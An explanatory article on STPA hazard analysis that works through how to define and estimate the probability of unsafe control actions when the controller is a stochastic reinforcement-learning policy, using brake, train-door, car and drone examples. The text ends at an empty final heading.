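# Putting probabilities on unsafe control actions when the controller is a stochastic learned policy

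## What is an unsafe control action, and why do learned policies strain the idea?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Its main product is a list of unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous for a controller to give or withhold in stated circumstances. The controller can be a person, software or a whole organisation. Software controllers have usually followed rules that engineers wrote and could look up. Some controllers are now neural networks that learned their behaviour by trial and error, and some of those choose their actions partly at random. A few engineers have therefore begun to attach probabilities to unsafe control actions, estimating how often they will occur.

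Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based STPA on the view that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Older methods such as fault tree analysis trace accidents to parts that break. The Mars Polar Lander is a common example of a control failure. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in them produced a brief false signal of touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Her MIT colleague Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed exactly as its designers intended.

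Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but acknowledges that scientific comparisons with the older methods are only beginning. The US Federal Aviation Administration has published *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). The standard manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), divides the work into four steps and illustrates them with an airliner's automatic brakes.

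### Losses, hazards and control loops

In the first step, the analysts decide what they want to prevent. A loss is anything that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable to lose, such as lives, the aircraft, a mission or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. Hazards are limited to states that the designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a town, so they define the hazard as the release of the material. A state is also not a hazard if the system has to pass through it to do its job. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight could crash.

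For the braking example, Leveson and Thomas start from the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and divide it into more specific hazards. The two that matter here are too little deceleration on landing (H-4.1 in their numbering) and deceleration after V1 during takeoff (H-4.3). V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The flight crew is at the top, the wheel brakes are at the bottom, and between them is a computer, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU). One of its functions, Autobrake, applies the brakes automatically after a landing or a rejected takeoff if the crew has armed it. The crew can also disarm the unit and brake by hand. Feedback to the BSCU includes wheel speed and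 the weight on the wheels, which its software uses to work out whether the aircraft has landed.

Every controller in the diagram contains a control algorithm, which chooses commands, and a process model. The process model stores what the controller takes to be true of the world, such as whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground, and whether it is skidding. Leveson and Thomas call these contents beliefs, for computers as well as for people.

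### Unsafe control actions

The third step produces the list of unsafe control actions (UCAs). Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Analysts consider four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe, then invert each UCA they find into a constraint on the controller.

| Type of UCA | Autobrake example | Constraint on the controller |
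|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Provided | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown | Must start to brake within a set number of seconds after touchdown |
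| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Must not stop braking before the aircraft reaches taxi speed |

The first row is easy to overlook because it concerns a command that is never given, but doing nothing can be a UCA. The second row also covers commands of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly during the landing roll or braking harder on one side than the other. The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. If the designers replaced the continuous brake command with separate "start" and "stop" signals, the same danger would appear in the third row, as a stop signal that comes too early.

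A complete entry has five parts. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is BSCU Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, the context is a normal takeoff, and the tag in brackets links the entry to the hazard. The analysis assumes the worst case, so the entry stands even if an alert crew would usually switch the unit off in time.

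Whether a control action is unsafe depends mostly on its context. Braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were dangerous in every context. Stating the context also makes it possible to write a constraint that a programmer can implement and a tester can check. Inverting the entry gives a constraint of the form "must not provide X when Y", such as "Autobrake must not provide the brake command when the aircraft is making a normal takeoff".

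Y has to be the true state of the aircraft and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas warn against a version of the takeoff entry in which Autobrake brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". Such a false belief is only one possible cause of the unsafe action. A programming error could also apply the brakes during takeoff, even if the process model was accurate. An entry that names the true state covers every cause. Similarly, Thomas's UCA for the Mars lander is that the computer disables the thrusters when the spacecraft is in the air, and the computer's false record of a landing is part of the explanation.

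### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios to explain how unsafe control actions and losses could occur. In some scenarios, a safe command is not carried out properly. For example, the BSCU sends the brake command, but a hydraulic leak leaves the brakes without pressure. Other scenarios explain why a UCA occurs, such as Autobrake failing to brake during the landing roll. Leveson and Thomas describe one possible cause involving the anti-skid function, which releases and reapplies the brakes in pulses. During a pulse, the wheel-speed signal may briefly read zero, so the process model records that the aircraft has stopped and the algorithm does not command braking. In another scenario, the aircraft lands on a wet runway and the wheels skim over the water without turning fast enough to signal touchdown to the BSCU.

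Finding such paths depends on knowing how the controller works. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives analysts a standard question for cases where the controller had correct information but still acted unsafely: "Why would <Controller> make this decision?" The simplest way to answer it is to ask the engineers who know the design. On one real project, they took less than 15 minutes to answer, explaining, for example, that the controller defaults to a certain output under a certain condition and ignores two other inputs.

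### Policies that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the software, called an agent, receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it can expect, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Safety affects training only through this sum, for instance as a penalty for flying too close to a tree.

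Training produces a policy, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of action a in context c is usually written π(a|c). When there are only a few possible actions, the network's last layer typically converts the actions' scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

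The randomness is often a training device, because an agent that never tries new actions can get stuck with mediocre behavior. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, describes a common scheme in which the agent acts at random a fixed share of the time while it learns, and always takes its top-rated action afterwards. Turning off the random draw still leaves some uncertainty, because the context in a UCA is the true state, while the network receives only sensor readings, which vary between landings even when the true state is the same. A deterministic network with noisy sensors can therefore brake on one landing and not on another, even though the analyst has recorded the same context for both.

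A hand-written rule also relies on noisy sensors, but an engineer can read it. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes how the software of an Airbus A320 checked that the aircraft had landed before allowing the thrust reversers, which help it stop, to deploy. The thresholds were 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of 72 knots. In one accident, the reversers stayed shut for nine seconds after touchdown, the pilots could not override the software, and the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. The rule was a bad one for that landing, but anyone who reads the two thresholds can work out before the first flight which landings will cause trouble, such as a soft touchdown in a crosswind or a landing on a flooded runway.

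Suppose a trained network replaces Autobrake and makes a single choice at touchdown, whether to brake. On a dry runway, to use invented numbers, it brakes with probability 0.98 at 130 knots and 0.97 at 132 knots, with everything else the same. The code contains no rule for 132 knots. Each probability is the result of many thousands of multiplications, and the engineers who trained the network can't explain its decision any better than anyone else can. They can run it repeatedly at both speeds and count how often it brakes.

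A group led by Steven Senczyszyn at Michigan Technological University calls STPA "not Sufficient for RL" in its slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), arguing that reinforcement learning is end-to-end, with no separate modules between observation and action for an analyst to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) argues that the control logic is spread across the whole network, so analysts struggle to isolate the decision behind any one command. Trying every action in every state soon becomes impossible when speeds and angles vary continuously. Other researchers have built tools that mathematically prove facts about a network's behaviour, but Senczyszyn and colleagues point to severe difficulties in scaling them up.

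"Not sufficient" is a fair description of the fourth step but too strong for the other three. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) used the ordinary method on an XQ-58A, an uncrewed military aircraft that agents trained by reinforcement learning flew in tests from July 2023. They treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the safeguards around it would be adequate. They found gaps in those safeguards. For example, one clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range, but it could not stop an unsafe combination of commands that were each within range, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The steps that define hazards, control structure and UCAs still worked with a learned controller. But the analysis can't show how the network usually behaves, because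 it assumes the network could do anything.

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly around obstacles, listed its unsafe control actions (UCAs) under the four standard types, and then flew it past a single tree 20 times in each of several winds. It succeeded every time in still air, 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second and 55% of the time at 9 metres per second. They attributed the failures in the stronger wind mainly to one UCA, evasive action of the wrong strength. Getting past the tree is a looser test than never acting unsafely, since even in still air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres that the safety constraint allowed. Still, with the same tree and the same stated wind of 9 metres per second, the drone got past on some runs and failed on others.

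The constraints from the third step cannot express a result like that. One of them requires Autobrake to brake during the landing roll when armed. On a strict reading, the imaginary network violates this constraint at 130 knots, where it withholds the brakes with probability 0.02, and at 132 knots, where the probability is 0.03. But the usual last layer gives every available action a probability above zero, so on that reading such a network violates every constraint on those actions in every context. A lapse that would occur once in a billion landings counts the same as one that would occur on every second landing. An engineer can still use STPA to establish that withholding the brakes is unsafe in a given context, but whether the controller does withhold them no longer has a useful yes-or-no answer.

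## What would the probability be a probability of?

Engineers can estimate how often a controller takes actions that analysts have judged unsafe. To combine the judgment and the estimate in one formula, they need the judgment in mathematical form. Thomas (2013) developed such a form in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

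### The unsafe set

Thomas sorts hazardous control actions, his term there for UCAs, into only two types, "provided" and "not provided". He describes each context by a combination of values, such as "train stopped, no emergency, not aligned with the platform". Analysts' verdicts are recorded in two true-or-false functions. HP is true when giving the command in that context results in a hazard, and HNP is true when not giving it does.

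His running example is a controller for train doors. The hazards include doors opening on a moving train and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. The last column below lists the options he marks as hazardous in each context.

| Context | Opening the doors | Not opening the doors | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train moving, no emergency | Hazardous | Not hazardous | {open} |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Hazardous | Not hazardous | {open} |
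| Stopped at a platform, doorway clear, no emergency | Not hazardous | Not hazardous | empty |
| Stopped at a platform, person caught in the doorway, no emergency | Not hazardous | Hazardous | {do not open} |
| Stopped, emergency | Not hazardous if prompt | Hazardous | {do not open} |

The unsafe set U(c) contains every action that is unsafe in context c. If a controller can give several commands at once, an action belongs to U(c) when it includes a command for which HP is true or leaves out a command for which HNP is true. Doing nothing can therefore belong to U(c). For a command with a magnitude, such as braking force, U(c) may be a range of values.

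Software can list every combination of command and context, but Thomas leaves it to engineers to remove the harmless ones, using their knowledge of the system. He expects this to be necessary because a complete system model seldom exists early in a project. If the team wrongly removes a dangerous combination, that action will count as safe in every later calculation, however often the controller takes it.

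Sometimes both giving and withholding a command are hazardous. Thomas gives the example of a fire on a moving train, where open doors could injure passengers and closed doors could trap them. If the analysts mark both options as hazardous, U(c) contains everything the controller can do, and the probability of an unsafe action is 1 for any policy. The fault is then in the train's design. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way into the next car, which would make it safe to keep the doors closed.

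### One context, then all of them

In a single context, the unsafe-action probability is the total probability that the policy gives to the actions in the unsafe set:

π(U(c)|c) = sum of π(a|c) over all actions a in U(c)

Averaging this over the contexts that the controller will meet, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the overall unsafe-action probability p:

p = ∫ π(U(c)|c) μ(dc)

Here μ is the context distribution, which gives each context its weight. For a short list of contexts, the integral is a sum of products.

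An invented car with a learned emergency brake serves as an example. The car encounters only three contexts, and at each decision its network chooses between no braking, gentle braking and hard braking. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) applied STPA to an emergency brake of this kind, controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. One of the UCAs it lists is that the network does not provide the correct action signal.

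| Context | Weight | Unsafe set | Unsafe-action probability | Contribution to p | Share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.989 | Hard braking, because a car behind could hit it | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5% |
| Wet road | 0.010 | Hard braking, because the car could skid | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian hidden by a van | 0.001 | No braking | 0.02 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |

The contributions add up to p ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one unsafe choice in about 45,000 decisions. The rarest context accounts for 91% of the total. Eliminating every needless emergency stop on clear roads would reduce p by less than 5%, but halving the failures with hidden pedestrians would reduce it by 45%.

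The weights depend partly on the controller. A car that follows others closely will meet more emergencies than one that leaves more space, so μ has to describe the contexts that arise under this policy. Retraining the network can change the weights as well as the probabilities. The calculations below assume the weights are correct.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train agents under safety limits, use a closely related quantity, the expected safety cost. They assign a cost to each action in each state and limit the total that the policy is expected to accumulate. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven such limits, with costs between 0 and 1. If an action costs 1 when it is in the unsafe set and 0 otherwise, the expected cost of a decision is the probability that the chosen action is unsafe.

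### Sensor noise and deterministic policies

The network receives only an observation o of the context c, such as a camera image. Let q(o|c) be the probability of each observation in a given context, and let n(a|o) be the probability that the network chooses action a after that observation. Then

π(a|c) = sum of n(a|o) × q(o|c) over all observations o

Suppose the camera catches the hidden pedestrian's feet under the van 98% of the time, and the network fails to brake with probability 0.001 when the feet are in the picture and 0.95 when they are not. The unsafe-action probability is then 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.01998, which rounds to the 0.02 in the table. Almost all of it comes from the images without feet. Senczyszyn and colleagues' testing method disturbs this link between state and observation by adding noise to a drone's sensors, blocking up to half its field of view and delaying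 its readings by up to five frames.

If the network is instead deterministic, so that it always brakes when it detects feet and never brakes when it does not, the unsafe-action probability becomes exactly 0.02. The chance then comes entirely from the camera.

If the sensors are also perfect, a deterministic policy is either always safe or always unsafe in each fully specified context. It still has a p, which is the total weight of the contexts where it acts unsafely. Engineers have long used this argument to measure the reliability of ordinary software. A faulty program fails every time it receives an input that triggers the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, as *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* points out.

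Switching off a policy's random choices makes little difference in the car example, but it can make a large difference in other cases. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained agents on simplified video games and calculated the exact probabilities of various outcomes. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the probability of an eventual collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action in each state, but 1 when it made its usual random choices. The climb had no time limit, so even a small chance of collision per step could build up to certainty. In the two other games, both calculations gave the same results. An engineer who tests a policy with its random choices switched off therefore can't assume that the result holds when they are on.

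### Whether a hazard follows

Three kinds of chance lie between a learned policy and a hazard: what the controller chooses, which contexts it meets, and whether an unsafe action actually leads to the hazard. The first two are in p, with sensor noise counted as part of the controller's choice. Including the last would mean multiplying each unsafe action by the probability that a hazard follows it:

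h = ∫ [sum of π(a|c) × P(hazard | c, a) over a in U(c)] μ(dc)

Gross and Spieker do this kind of multiplication in a small grid world. Their policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to square B with probability 0.2, so the agent reaches B by that route with probability 0.06.

STPA's worst-case assumption amounts to setting P(hazard | c, a) to 1, which turns h into p. Engineers then don't need to estimate how often a driver behind reacts in time, or how often a pedestrian steps back. But p is likely to be much higher than the rate of hazards that unsafe actions cause, so comparing it with accident statistics makes little sense. p also excludes hazards that arise when the controller acts safely, such as those from a hydraulic leak after a correct brake command.

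Leaving this chance at its worst case makes p sensitive to how the analysts define the contexts. "Pedestrian hidden by a van" does not specify whether the pedestrian is about to step into the road, so the worst-case assumption is that they are, and every failure to brake counts as unsafe. Suppose the analysts split the context in two because only one hidden pedestrian in 50 steps out, and they now count a failure to brake as unsafe only for those who do. The contribution of hidden pedestrians falls from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁷, and p falls to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a ninth of the earlier figure, although the car and the streets are the same.

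Analysts can limit this effect by including in the context only what is already true when the controller acts. A step that the pedestrian takes a second later is then part of what follows. Analysts must still use some judgment, because the direction in which the pedestrian is walking is already a fact, and a good deal about the next second can be inferred from it. Two values of p are comparable only if both analyses separated the context from what follows in the same way.

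Test engineers often treat all these influences together. In an introduction to testing autonomous systems in simulation, the Stanford AI Lab groups sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users as "disturbances". In the formula for p, sensor noise changes π(a|c) and weather changes μ. Other road users can enter through μ, if the context describes them, or through the worst-case assumption.

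### Average, worst context and tail

A single average hides how the risk varies between contexts. A second car with an unsafe-action probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every context would have the same p as the first, but it would almost always brake for hidden pedestrians, while the first car fails to brake for one in 50. Other summaries distinguish the two cars.

| Summary | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
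| Average over all contexts (p) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average over the worst 10% of contexts | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average over the worst 1% of contexts | 0.0021 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Worst context | 0.02 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The worst-context probability is the easiest to explain and the closest in spirit to STPA, but it ignores how often each context occurs. If hidden pedestrians became ten times rarer, p would fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, but the worst-context probability would still be 0.02. It also changes when analysts divide contexts more finely. Suppose half the hidden pedestrians appear at dusk, when the car fails to brake with probability 0.035, and half in daylight, when it fails with probability 0.005. Splitting the context raises the worst-context probability from 0.02 to 0.035 but leaves p unchanged, because failing to brake is unsafe in both halves. With continuous speeds,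 distances and light levels, a thorough search could probably find a context in which almost any network nearly always acts unsafely.

The two middle rows are tail averages, which in finance go by the name of conditional value at risk. To calculate one, an engineer ranks the contexts from most to least dangerous, takes the most dangerous ones until their weights add up to a chosen share, and averages over that share only. For the first car, the worst 1% consists of the hidden pedestrians, with weight 0.001, and enough of the wet road to make up the other 0.009:

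(0.001 × 0.02 + 0.009 × 0.0001) / 0.01 ≈ 0.0021

At a share of 100% the tail average equals p, and at 0.1% it equals the value for the worst context. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the share, and that choice can change the result nearly a thousandfold. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions limits on such percentile risks among the safety requirements its training method can handle.

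An engineer who wants to know how many unsafe actions to expect from a fleet needs p. These summaries are of little use for deciding what to fix. The full list of contexts, with the contribution of each, is better for that than any single number.

### From one decision to a whole journey

A probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ sounds small, but it applies to one decision, and a controller may make many decisions every second. If decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in N of them is

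1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For 1,000 decisions, this gives about 2.2%. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take less than two minutes of driving, and the probability over an hour is about 55%. A claim that a controller acts unsafely "with probability 2.2 × 10⁻⁵" therefore means little unless it specifies "per decision", "per hour" or "per journey".

Independence is a poor assumption for a car, because contexts persist. A road that is wet now will almost certainly be wet a tenth of a second later, and a van may hide the same pedestrian for several seconds. In an extreme case, each stretch of 1,000 decisions stays in one context. The chance of at least one unsafe action in a stretch is then about 0.1% on a clear road, 9.5% on a wet road and nearly 100% with a hidden pedestrian. The average, weighted by how often each context occurs, is 0.29%, far below the 2.2% for independent decisions.

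The expected number of unsafe actions per stretch is 0.022 in both cases. With persistent contexts, the actions occur in bursts, with an average of 20 in a stretch with a hidden pedestrian, so fewer stretches contain any. That doesn't make the car safer, because bursts can be more dangerous than scattered lapses. A car can usually recover from braking a tenth of a second late, but not from a whole second without braking.

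Engineers can still bound the chance of at least one unsafe action in a whole journey without knowing how decisions depend on one another. The chance is at most the expected number of unsafe actions, N × p. This is Boole's inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to show that a cap on the expected number of unsafe states also caps the chance of entering any. The chance is at least p, which it would equal if every unsafe journey were unsafe at every decision. For 1,000 decisions by the example car, the limits are 0.0022% and 2.2%. The independent calculation gives almost exactly the upper limit, so it is cautious here.

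The gap between the limits matters when training a policy to keep whole journeys safe. The requirement might be that the car stays out of unsafe states throughout a journey with a probability of at least 99%. Researchers often replace this requirement with an average over time steps, which is easier to optimise. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) makes this substitution and acknowledges that a good average is necessary for a safe journey but not sufficient. A car that acts unsafely exactly once in every 1,000-decision journey makes 99.9% of its decisions safely but never completes a safe journey.

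### Commands that come too late

The formula for p assumes that analysts can judge each decision separately. They can do this for "provided" and "not provided" UCAs, but not for UCAs that concern timing, because whether a brake command is late, for example, depends on when the need for it arose.

*FSTPA-I* (Asare, Lach and Stankovic, 2013) presents a formal version of STPA that includes time. It describes each event by its starting state, the command, and the earliest and latest times at which the command may take effect. In one example, a high-energy power source sits behind a door. Having the door open while the power is on is hazardous only if it lasts too long, because the computer needs a moment to detect the open door before it can cut the power.

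Asare and colleagues also show how a loose use of "too late" can mislead analysts. An earlier STPA study examined how astronauts capture an uncrewed Japanese cargo craft with the International Space Station's robotic arm. Before the capture, controllers on the ground enable a mechanism that lets the craft detach in an emergency. The study concluded that enabling it too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues point out that if the command arrives after the capture has begun, the craft may be unable to detach in an emergency.

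Thomas deals with the problem by moving time into the context. He replaces "pilot executes passing maneuver too late" with "pilot executes passing maneuver after clearance has expired", which an analyst can judge at a single moment. He covers stopping too soon in the same way, by treating "stop" as a separate command. Later users of his tables still have to deal with timing. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses the types of UCA to further specify when sending or not sending a command is hazardous.

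The same method works for a learned policy. If the car must brake within half a second of coming up to the hidden pedestrian and decides ten times a second, analysts can define the context as "pedestrian hidden, and no braking at the last four decisions". Failing to brake is unsafe only in that context. But how often the car enters the context depends on its previous four decisions, so analysts can't look up that frequency in traffic statistics. They have to run the policy through the whole sequence of states and actions, known as a trajectory.

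The per-decision figure of 0.02 is not enough to answer this. If the decisions were independent, the car would miss all five with probability 0.02⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But feet the camera cannot see now will probably still be out of view half a second later. If they stay out of view for all five decisions, the probability is about 0.02 × 0.95⁵, or 1.5%, which is nearly five million times higher. Testing only single decisions would give 0.02 in both cases.

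## Should a probability replace the yes-or-no judgment?

Analysts have to decide which actions are unsafe in which contexts before they can calculate p, because the formula contains the unsafe set. A probability therefore can't replace that decision, but it could replace the rule that analysts derive from it. At present they write that Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff. They could instead write that it may do so in at most, say, one takeoff in ten million.

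### The case for "must not"

STPA is a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas don't debate which circumstances are more likely. A brake command early in the takeoff run may do no harm, but one just after V1 with a strong tailwind may send the aircraft off the runway. Engineers want to prevent the command in both cases, so the constraint doesn't depend on how likely each case is. Similarly, the BSCU's failure to brake stays on the list of unsafe control actions even if there is a safeguard, such as a second braking system that bypasses the BSCU, because the safeguard might not work when the crew needs it.

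Engineers who do rate likelihood often use a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. The US military's standard version has likelihood ratings from "frequent" down to "improbable". Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Past records describe older systems, and a new system usually contains more software and less familiar technology. Even if the design never changes, people will come to use the system differently.

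Her main example is an upgrade of the Black Hawk, a military helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable because the hardware was duplicated and the software process was rigorous. Leveson replies that duplicates protect against parts wearing out, and software doesn't wear out. Careful programming doesn't help either if the requirements left something out, and she traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements. An STPA of the same helicopter found realistic and fairly likely ways for each of the "improbable" failures to happen. The official assessment also rated the loss of external communications as unlikely, although such a loss had contributed to a 1994 friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks.

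In a second case, the operators of a new naval vessel relied on the official assessment and ignored an STPA of its positioning system. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the collision sounds like one of the scenarios in the STPA. She describes her evidence as anecdotal, and she was comparing her own method with its rivals. But she has a plausible explanation for such errors, taken from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky: people who can't easily think of a cause for an event tend to judge it unlikely.

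Estimates for hardware can be wrong too. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer that expected cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

### Strength of controls instead of likelihood

Leveson still wants to help engineers decide which dangers to tackle first. She proposes keeping the risk matrix but judging likelihood by how strongly engineers could control each cause of a hazard. She gives four ranks as one possible scale. The examples below apply them to the invented car, whose camera sometimes misses the feet of a pedestrian behind a van.

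| Rank | Strongest control available | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the cause through design and high assurance | Run the car only on roads closed to pedestrians |
| 2 | Make the cause rarer, or control it, through design | Add a camera low on the bumper, so that feet are out of view less often |
| 3 | Detect the cause when it occurs and limit its effects | Add a radar that brakes if someone steps out |
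| 4 | Rely on training and procedures alone | Tell the driver to watch for people near parked vans |

The ranking applies to causes because the same UCA can have causes of different ranks. In one Black Hawk UCA, the crew does not press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor. If faulty instruments misled the crew, engineers can add redundant ones. If the crew misunderstood how the flight computers would carry out their inputs, the remedies are a clearer interface and better training.

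Engineers can use such a scale before there is anything to test, when design changes are still cheap. Leveson's group did something similar for NASA while comparing hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Experts scored each safety measure's likely effectiveness from 1 to 4, and also scored its cost and difficulty. A program combined these scores with severity to rank the designs. Leveson does not object to numbers as such. She concedes that her scale assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, but she considers this assumption better than making up probabilities "out of thin air".

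The scale is too coarse for comparing learned policies. Suppose one car's network fails to brake for one hidden pedestrian in 50 and another's fails for one in 5,000, but both cars have the same cameras and backup radar. Both cars get the same rank because their available controls are the same.

### The case for a rate

An engineer can't use a flat prohibition to choose between the two networks either, because both sometimes fail to brake and so violate it.

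The drone tests by Senczyszyn and colleagues show how much information a yes-or-no verdict would discard. In still air with a single tree, the drone's success rate was 100%. It fell to 90% when a cluster of three trees replaced the single tree, and to 40% with a single tree in a wind of 18 metres per second. A check of the minimum distance would already have failed the drone in still air with one tree, so the verdict could not have shown either drop.

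The same difficulty affects attempts to improve a policy. Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to the failures by adding training stages with progressively stronger wind and by penalising the drone for flying too close to obstacles. If retraining halves the violations, the yes-or-no judgment stays the same because the constraint is still violated, so only a rate can show the progress.

A rate also lets engineers decide when to stop testing. No amount of testing can prove that a stochastic policy never acts unsafely, but engineers can calculate how many decisions without an unsafe action would show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the rate is below a limit such as one in 1,000.

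### Guesses and measurements

Leveson mainly criticizes probabilities that are guesses. The Black Hawk's assessors had to judge how likely it was that the requirements had a gap or that a new cockpit would confuse its crew, but they had only one design and no series of similar designs in which to count the gaps. Leveson and Thomas argue more generally that engineers can assign probabilities to failures only if the failures follow a probability distribution, and that software and people do not satisfy this assumption.

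A stochastic policy satisfies this condition by design. For a single observation, engineers can read the probabilities from the last layer. To include sensor noise, they can freeze the network, simulate the same context 100,000 times and count the unsafe actions. They don't have to imagine a cause for any of these actions, so the bias Leveson describes doesn't affect the count.

It can still affect the choice of contexts, because someone has to think of a hidden pedestrian before the simulator can include one. Running the network also doesn't show how often such pedestrians occur on real streets. If their weight is 0.003 instead of 0.001, p rises from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, although the network has not changed. Leveson's objection is therefore much stronger for μ, the context distribution, than for π(a|c).

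Even a good measurement of π(a|c) holds only for the version of the network that the engineers tested, so a team that retrains its network has to measure again. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found a kind of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards.

Engineers may also treat an acceptable rate as permission to stop improving the design. Suppose the limit for the car is p = 5 × 10⁻⁵. At 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ the car passes, and the team may never consider making it slow down beside parked vans, although it fails to brake for one hidden pedestrian in 50. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that their drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if conditions otherwise stayed close to those in training. At that wind speed it had failed on one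 run in 20. An engineer applying an absolute prohibition would have had to explain those failures before approving the drone.

In a 2020 talk, summarised in the blog post *All we can do is find problems*, Leveson argued that hazard analysis can find problems but cannot prove that there are none. She concluded that analysts should explore a system rather than try to confirm that it is safe. A target rate encourages a team to look for confirmation. But a prohibition that every network breaks does little to help the team decide which violations to fix first. A sensible compromise is to accept a rate only for causes that the team has shown it cannot design out.

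### Using both

The simplest way to combine the approaches is to use STPA to define the unsafe set and testing to measure how often the policy enters it. Senczyszyn and colleagues take roughly this position. They keep the worst-case assumption that every UCA leads to its hazard, but also aim to estimate how likely each loss scenario is.

The first half of this arrangement already works for learned controllers. Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems, including a reinforcement learning controller that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and found that identifying UCAs carried over to AI with "minimal modification". One of their UCAs is that the pump fails to release the required insulin at a given time. An analyst can recognise this as unsafe without knowing how often it happens. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) likewise uses the standard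 four types of UCA to study how people might lose control of AI systems.

Researchers are also still improving the yes-or-no analysis. *FASR* (2026) presents a tool that finds UCAs automatically by treating them as undesirable deviations in a controller's actions. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), engineers draw their system in SysML, a standard diagram language. The tool translates the diagrams into a formal language, analyses which deviations the system can tolerate and reports the UCAs. Its developers demonstrated it on an aircraft's brake control unit and asked nine people to try it, and most found it useful.

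*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. A language model must fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a type. Neither tool calculates probabilities, but a UCA missing from the list is also missing from p, so more complete lists make the estimates more reliable.

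### A limit for each context

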